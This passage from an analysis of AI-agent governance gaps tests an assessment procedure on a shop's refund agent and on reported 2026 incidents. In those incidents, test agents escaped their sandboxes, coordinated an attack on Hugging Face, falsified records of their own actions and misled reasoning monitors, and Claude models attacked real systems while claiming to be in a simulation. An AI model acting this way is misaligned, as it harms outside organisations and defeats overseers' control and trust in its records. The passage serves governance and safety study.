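2. For each action, write down what oversight, accountability and auditability require.
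3. Name the law, standard, contract or company rule that supplies each of these.
4. Check whether whoever holds the duty can fulfil it in practice, and could later prove it.
5. Label whatever is missing as a gap in coverage, assignment, means or evidence.

The labels follow that order. If no duty applies, there is nothing more to test. If one does, the assessor needs to know who holds it before checking whether they have the means to carry it out, and only then whether they can prove that they did. Closing one gap may expose another, so the assessor should check an entry again after each repair.

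*AI Agents Under EU Law* also starts with an inventory of the agent's external actions, its data, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. It then identifies which EU laws apply by checking whether each tool processes personal data, connects to a smart device, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or works in a regulated sector. These checks don't show what those laws leave out.

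An inventory also omits any action that nobody thought of. The list of risks used at the audit firm Eticas had the same problem. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) checked it against NIST's list of 12 generative AI risks and found that it covered seven directly and four partly, and missed intellectual property. Someone assessing an agent could similarly check whether it has each of the thirteen capabilities listed by Khoo and colleagues.

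### A shop's refund agent

Suppose an online shop in the EU has an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, pays refunds of up to €200 and writes back. It receives 250 emails a day and pays 100 refunds. The payment company rejects any refund above €200 and holds the others for an hour before sending them. A support manager, who works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., can cancel a refund during that hour. To catch fraud, the agent applies rules the manager wrote, such as refusing a customer's fourth claim in a month.

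The shop wants the agent only to read orders, but the login it gave the agent can also change them. Changing orders therefore goes on the list too, marked as not permitted. In the table, a label in bold marks a gap, and the other entries show what meets the need.

| What the agent can do | Oversight | Accountability | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read customers' emails | **Means:** data protection law requires security, but the manager can't check 250 emails a day for hidden instructions | Data protection law makes the shop responsible | Under shop policy, the mail system keeps every email |
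| Look up orders and check for fraud | Under shop policy, the manager can read and change the fraud rules | Consumer law makes the shop answer for wrongly refused refunds, and it can explain each refusal | Under shop policy, the log names the rule behind each refusal |
| Change orders (not permitted) | **Assignment:** data protection law requires the shop to protect its records, but no employee has the job of checking the agent's login | Data protection law makes the shop responsible | Under shop policy, the order system records every change |
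| Pay refunds up to €200 | **Means:** shop policy tells the manager to stop wrong refunds, but most leave outside working hours | Shop policy makes the manager answer for refunds | **Evidence:** shop policy allows only justified refunds, but the log doesn't record the reason for paying |
| Write to customers | **Coverage:** no rule limits what the agent may promise | Contract and consumer law can hold the shop to what it tells customers | Under shop policy, the mail system keeps every email |

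The EU AI Act adds little here, because paying refunds isn't a high-risk use. The Act requires that customers know they are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't require anyone to oversee the payments. That would change if the shop also used the agent to decide which customers could buy on credit.

If claims arrive evenly around the clock, about 60 of the 100 daily refunds, worth up to €12,000 in total, are paid without the manager having a chance to cancel them. Shop policy still makes the manager answer for all of them, a position Elish calls a moral crumple zone, so someone who checked only accountability would have found nothing wrong.

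The €200 limit covers payments but not promises. The agent could write to a customer that the shop will refund €900, and the customer might be able to hold the shop to it, much as Jake Moffatt did with Air Canada. Khoo and colleagues include commitments as well as money in their definition of business transactions, so an assessor who used their list would have had a good chance of noticing this gap.

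The shop can close most of these gaps without any new law. It can hold overnight refunds until 9 a.m., give the agent a read-only login, record the reason for each refund, and have software hold back any message that promises more than €200.

Hidden instructions are harder to deal with. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that in February 2026 Spain's data protection authority adopted a "rule of 2" for agents, under which an agent without human oversight shouldn't combine untrusted input, sensitive data and actions that affect people. The refund agent combines all three. Like GovTech's register, the table lists actions separately, so the assessor should also read down the first column for dangerous combinations. The shop could avoid this one by having a separate program extract the order number and complaint type from each email, so the agent that pays refunds never reads a stranger's text.

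### Handing the fraud check to another company

Fraudsters eventually learn the shop's rules, so the shop buys fraud checks from another company. The refund agent now sends the customer's name, message and order history to that company's agent, which answers "genuine" or "suspicious". The refund agent then pays or refuses accordingly. The contract covers the price and how quickly the service must respond, but not explanations, records or mistakes.

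| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud check: oversight | The manager could read and change the rules | **Means:** the manager sees only the verdict and can't correct the other agent |
| Fraud check: accountability | The shop made the decision and could explain it | **Assignment:** the companies haven't agreed who explains a wrong verdict or pays for a missed fraud |
| Fraud check: auditability | The shop's log named the rule | **Evidence:** the reasons are in the other company's log, with no shared number to connect the two |
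| Write to customers: accountability | The shop could give a customer the real reason for a refusal | **Means:** the shop still owes an answer but doesn't know the reason |

Data protection law closes part of this gap, depending on the fraud company's role. If the company only processes data on the shop's instructions, the shop has a right to information and audits. If it also adds the customers to its own database and uses that to judge claims at other shops, it is a controller for that use, which the shop's audit right doesn't cover. *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises companies to settle and document these roles, since they are a legal question that can't be resolved in software.

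The AI Act is again little help. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Even classifying an agent as high-risk might not help much because, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the draft standards of January 2026 don't address agents that delegate to one another, memory that builds up across sessions, or tools that an agent finds for itself.

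An autonomy level would have revealed none of these changes. On the scale of user roles, the refund agent was at about L4 before the shop bought the service, because it handled ordinary claims alone and left larger ones to the manager. It is still at L4 and, if anything, slightly less autonomous, since it now waits for another agent's verdict before it pays.

A single risk tier wouldn't have shown the new gaps either. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, a multi-agent system gets the tier of its riskiest member. The refund agent is already in the high tier because it executes payments, so the tier stays the same whichever agent the shop connects to it. The new gaps come from what the two companies have agreed to tell each other, which neither a tier nor an autonomy level measures.

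Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that agents widen the differences in what model providers, system providers and deployers know. The shop could narrow these differences by asking for a reason with each verdict, a shared reference number, access to the relevant logs and a contract clause on who pays for mistakes. It could repair its original gaps largely by itself, but these changes need another company's consent.

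### How researchers decide that a text covers a risk

Researchers have built much larger tables to find AI risks that laws and frameworks neglect. Their results depend heavily on what they count as coverage.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines how 684 US federal documents deal with 24 kinds of risk. For each risk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a document 1 if it didn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned it briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it gave measures with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph. Only nine documents mentioned risks from interactions between AI agents, and one of those scored 3. By comparison, 332 documents mentioned security weaknesses and attacks, and 73 of those scored 3.

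They also compared the attention each sector received with how vulnerable 272 experts thought it was. For each risk and sector they calculated:

divergence = (*v* − 1)/4 − *s*

Here *v* is the experts' vulnerability rating, from 1 to 5, and *s* is the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and scams, but only 20% of the documents on that risk mention finance. With a rating of 5, the divergence is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. Hung and colleagues warn that the two quantities aren't really comparable, so the scores can rank sectors but can't measure the size of a gap.

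Finance also shows why an empty cell in such a study may not be a governance gap. Financial companies must follow many laws that don't mention AI, and the collection of documents generally leaves those laws out. A similar study would miss most of the instruments in the refund agent's table for the same reason. The collection also includes proposed laws, so some filled cells represent duties that nobody has yet.

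The scores come from a larger project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which covers more than 1,000 documents, most of them American. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, a small test for a method they then applied to a whole archive. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the model tends to report coverage where a document merely contains governance language. The project also set aside a result on "governance failure" because the model misunderstood the category.

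The first of these errors makes the result on multi-agent risks more believable, because a model that tends to overstate coverage still placed those risks among the least covered.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues instead compared the risk definitions in their own list with the concepts in 18 laws, standards and research catalogues, separating close matches from weaker ones. For risks specific to agents, their table shows close matches in only three frameworks written for agents and two catalogues of AI risks, though their text counts only one of the catalogues. The EU AI Act and NIST's risk management framework have weaker matches, and ISO/IEC 42001 has none.

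Galdon Clavell and colleagues call their policy "named gaps over weak matches", because a strained match is likely to fail when somebody relies on it. The same rule is sensible for the refund agent's table. The AI Act's duty to tell customers about the AI is related to the agent's messages to them, but listing it under oversight would hide the fact that nobody limits what the agent promises. But even a close match only means that a document describes the same risk, and some of these documents are voluntary.

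An undated forum post, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, requires more for its top score. It grades 21 laws, frameworks and declarations on each of 29 risks: 0 for no mention, 1 for a reference, 2 for some provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average is 0.64, and only 2% of the scores are 3. Company frameworks score up to 2.3 on keeping AI under control, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act, but none scores 3 on any risk because they are voluntary. Autonomous agents didn't fit any of the 29 categories, so the average is at best indirect evidence about how well they are governed.

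Research on defences can show where a legal duty would be impossible to fulfil. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of an agent system they concern and how long an attack takes to unfold. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and three of those seven had documented attacks. A law requiring companies to prevent those attacks would close a gap in coverage but might create a gap in means, because companies might have no way to comply. However, one person classified all the papers, and companies may have unpublished defences.

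### Does context matter more than capability?

A shoe shop and an online pharmacy could use identical refund agents. A wrong message about returning shoes might cost a few euros, while a wrong message about a medicine could injure someone. Because the agents have the same capabilities, a list of capabilities seems to leave out what matters most, which is how much harm a mistake could do.

CSIS makes a version of this argument, and the EU AI Act likewise attaches most of its duties to a system's use. Khoo and colleagues also score a risk's impact in context, considering the sector, the purpose, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is.

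This is a good argument against ranking agents by capability alone, but the procedure uses the list of capabilities only to determine what the assessor has to examine. Context comes in at step 2, where the assessor decides what each action requires. The pharmacy might need a pharmacist to approve any message about doses, while the shoe shop could check a sample. Starting from context alone would miss some capabilities, because nothing about selling shoes suggests that an agent can change orders.

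### Staying just below a threshold

If a law required a person to approve refunds of €200 or more, some shops would set their agents' limit at €199. Labels are even easier to adjust. CSIS points out that vendors can avoid scrutiny by marketing a powerful agent as a simple assistant, and a developer could lower an agent's autonomy level by adding an approval button that users click without thinking.

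Lists of actions leave less room for manipulation. A login either can or can't send a payment, and an outsider can test which. If a shop removes its agent's access to payments to avoid a duty, the agent has become safer, so the rule has worked. Payment amounts are still easy to manipulate, though using a daily total would make that harder.

A company could also split one agent into two, so that one reads emails and the other looks up orders and makes payments. Neither agent would break the rule of 2 by itself, but a hidden instruction could still pass from the first to the second. Giving the pair the tier of its riskier member wouldn't solve this, since two medium-risk agents would still count as medium. The assessor has to list the actions of connected agents together, as if the agents were one system.

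### What groups of agents do

Suppose 500 shops use the same fraud-checking agent, and it wrongly marks a customer as suspicious, so none of them will give her a refund. Each shop's table would contain the same entries as before, and each shop would see only one refused claim. The harm comes from all 500 shops making the same mistake, which no shop could discover from its own records.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes coordinated attacks in which each agent's part looks harmless on its own. Testing each agent alone also wouldn't show whether they are safe together, since the teams in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments often behaved less safely than a single agent.

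The best reply to the objection is to apply the procedure to whoever can see the whole group. The fraud company's own table should include "judge refund claims for 500 shops", and overseeing that action requires somebody to notice when every shop refuses the same customer. This works when the agents share a supplier. The objection largely holds when agents from many companies react to one another, as they might in an online market, because there may be nobody who can see the whole group. A regulator could collect records from all the companies, but it would first need the power to do so and a way to match the records.

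### Rules that exist and rules that work

Seven of the frameworks that Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared address leaks of personal data, so a coverage table would have seven filled cells for that risk. In a published test they cite as an example, a March 2023 version of GPT-4 never revealed the email addresses in its prompt when given no examples of a leak. It revealed them in 51% of trials after one example and in 84% after three. Nobody could have predicted these figures from the filled cells. The test doesn't show that the frameworks failed, though, because the model is older than most of them.

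Step 4 partly answers this objection, because a rule doesn't count as meeting a need if the person responsible for following it can't do so. That was how the procedure found the night-time refunds. But the step shows only that the manager could cancel a wrong refund during the day, and the manager may still miss it.

To find out, the shop could plant false claims that the agent will accept and count how many the manager stops. If the manager stops all ten planted in the first month, the true share of such claims that the manager misses could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To bring that figure below 5%, the shop would need to plant about 60 claims, and the manager would have to stop them all. The shop might reasonably decide that this is too much trouble for refunds of €200, but skipping the test would be much harder to justify for a company whose agent can delete its customers'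 records.

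## The agent incidents of 2026 as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests. Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases, according to CNN (August 2026) and *The Indian Express* (September 2026).

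These incidents are a harder test of the procedure than a shop's refund agent. The operators had told their agents to practise hacking, hundreds of agents worked together in OpenAI's case, and the organisations they attacked had never agreed to deal with them.

### Seven hundred agents against Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, and to attack only a practice target using one specified flaw.

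About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR staff conducted with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement cited in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On July 19, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

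Many of the agents were stuck on their tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved any of 198 of the test's 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but expected the automated scorer to check how they got it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

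### Four incidents with Claude

In the incidents Anthropic describes, each model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run. An outside partner had built the exercises. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the online library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
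- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this as what the model believed. Anthropic later reran the model from several points in the transcript with stronger evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 generally carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased and its actions as reckless, and regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it wrote. An investigator who had only the written reasoning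 might have made the same mistake.

### The procedure applied to OpenAI's agents

The procedure begins by listing what the agents could do. OpenAI permitted them to attack the practice target. It didn't permit them to message one another, use the internet or enter other organisations' systems, but they turned out to be able to do all three. The table covers the third.

| What the action requires | What was in place | What happened | Gap |
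|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who can see it | Security alerts, and monitors that read models' reasoning, though not on this test | Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13; the alert that exposed them came on July 19 | Means |
| Someone who will stop it | On-call staff who investigated alerts | They let an earlier run continue after an alert on June 27 | Assignment |
| Someone who must answer for it | General law, and disputed duties under the EU AI Act | California sued in November; the EU has opened no formal investigation | Coverage |
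| Records that outsiders can check | The agents' transcripts and messages, which OpenAI held | METR reconstructed most of the attack, within limits that OpenAI set | Evidence |

OpenAI already had monitors that could have helped. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what had happened. OpenAI knew so little at the time that on July 17, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, it contacted the platform as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

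The label "assignment" is debatable. In late May an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board, but the leaders who handled a related incident in early July didn't understand the significance of the messages. On June 27 the on-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the run. They had much of the information they needed but misjudged the situation, and no list of duties would have revealed that error in advance. But OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, so the duty was probably unclear as well.

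The agents were also confused about who could authorise what. One paused after noting that using Hugging Face's systems was arguably unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A delegation record would have shown that no person had given the order. A few agents refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 that METR counted as active on the message board quickly joined the attack. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found in much smaller teams.

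Accountability was easier to assign than at PocketOS, because OpenAI had developed the models, chosen the test and run it. It was less clear in the Anthropic incidents, because a partner had built the exercises and somebody had to check that the internet connection was closed. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

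### Records that the agents could alter

METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. All the cases METR found were small experiments, but it can't rule out others that were harder to detect. A log therefore needs to be protected from the agent under investigation as well as from the company that keeps it.

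The transcripts were also too long for people to read in the time available, so METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attacking agents had run on. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

OpenAI gave METR generous access, but it also set the dates and agreed the questions in advance. The investigation didn't cover the warning signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure or whether the safeguards were adequate. Hugging Face separately recovered a record of about 17,600 agent actions, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). That record is valuable partly because OpenAI didn't control it. The two companies connected their investigations when they found they were looking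 at the same stolen credentials.

Keeping records doesn't help unless someone searches them. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 transcripts and missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January. Staff found it in August while collecting files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

### Duties that begin too late

The gap in coverage is the hardest to close. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Claude's incidents happened during Anthropic's regular pre-release evaluations. Many legal duties begin when a company sells a system or puts it into service, and the EU AI Act's exclusions for research and testing make it unclear how much of the Act applies before then. California's SB 53 covers internal use, but only for catastrophic risks.

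The classifications have a similar weakness. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by the user's role, which is little help in describing a test that runs thousands of agents with no user. The AI Agent Index excludes agents that companies use only internally.

A model reaches most of its users at release, but companies often remove its safeguards in earlier tests to find out what it can do without them. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. Rules that begin at release may therefore apply to a much safer version of the agent than the one that did the damage.

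Before testing an agent with its safeguards off, a developer should probably have to show that the environment is isolated, name someone with the authority to stop the run, and agree to report any escape. This duty would apply only to agents that may have strong hacking abilities. The developer may not know an agent's abilities before testing it, so it would have to assume they at least match those of its previous model. This seems better than requiring the usual safeguards in every test, which would defeat the purpose of tests that need them off, or requiring a licence for every experiment, which would burden researchers whose models can do little harm.

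Isolation won't suit every test. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate exercise, and the model took unauthorised actions there too, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Tests with internet access need someone monitoring them who can cut the connection immediately.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing dangerous models without proper oversight. It relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. These laws apply whether or not a model has been released, so general laws like these may cover conduct that AI statutes miss.

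According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

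The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". By June 27, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in this evaluation were messaging one another and probing the internal network, which makes the claim persuasive about another escape but less so about hundreds of agents organising an attack on another company. One of the investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence and described what had surprised her. How much this helps OpenAI will depend on how specific a prediction the court requires.

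The suit seeks up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties would total at most $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to surrender profits, would matter far more to a company of its size.

### The planned EU investigations

The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations. These could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Officially, the Commission has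 said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents, because both companies were running tests. A formal investigation would force the Commission to take a position, and a fine would probably lead to a court ruling.

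### Changes in company monitoring

OpenAI is extending its monitoring to tests like the one in July and training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. In October, outside testers reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

Anthropic has added live monitors that can block an action, and found that they reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. Its separate monitors that review reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. A monitor that checked where the traffic was going wouldn't have depended on that claim.

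METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents too. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period when they happened and to employees who may share confidential information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the findings. This would reduce the gap in evidence, but companies could still decline to do it.

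### What a profile would have caught

Suppose an assessor had graded OpenAI's agents in June. The agents worked alone within a restricted environment, so their autonomy would have been about A.4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. Using GovTech's list, the assessor would have recorded that they could run code. Their hacking ability was known, since the test existed to measure it. These facts should have been enough for the assessor to ask what would happen if the agents got out of the environment.

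The efficacy grade would have been much less useful. An agent with intermediate impact gets E.2 in a sealed simulation but should get E.4 on another company's live servers, because nobody can make data private again once an outsider has copied it. The assessor would have chosen the lower grade because they had been told that the environment was sealed. An assessor of Anthropic's tests would have made the same error by relying on the same false information that Claude received. A better profile would grade the agent twice, once for the intended environment and once for whatever it could reach if the barrier failed.

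Neither main framework grades persistence, though it contributed heavily to the attack. METR's report, using OpenAI's term, calls the main model a "highly-persistent internal model". *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* does grade persistence and might have drawn attention to the model's persistence.

A profile of one agent would also have missed the coordination. GovTech's list includes delegating to other agents, but OpenAI hadn't enabled this for these tests, so an honest developer would have left it off the form. METR thinks the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. To find the coordination, the assessor would have had to ask how many agents were running at once and what they shared. Tens of thousands were running, and agents had been leaving one another notes since May.

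Capability grades would have done little to predict how each model behaved online. Anthropic's internal research model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5, but it stopped when it realised its targets were real. Stopping may have been luck, since the model usually continued in Anthropic's reruns. In a simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't revealed misalignment this severe.

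Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue its attack when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. None of the original instructions in the four incidents specified which systems Claude could attack. An assessor following the procedure would have noticed this omission at the first step, when marking which actions the agent had permission to take.
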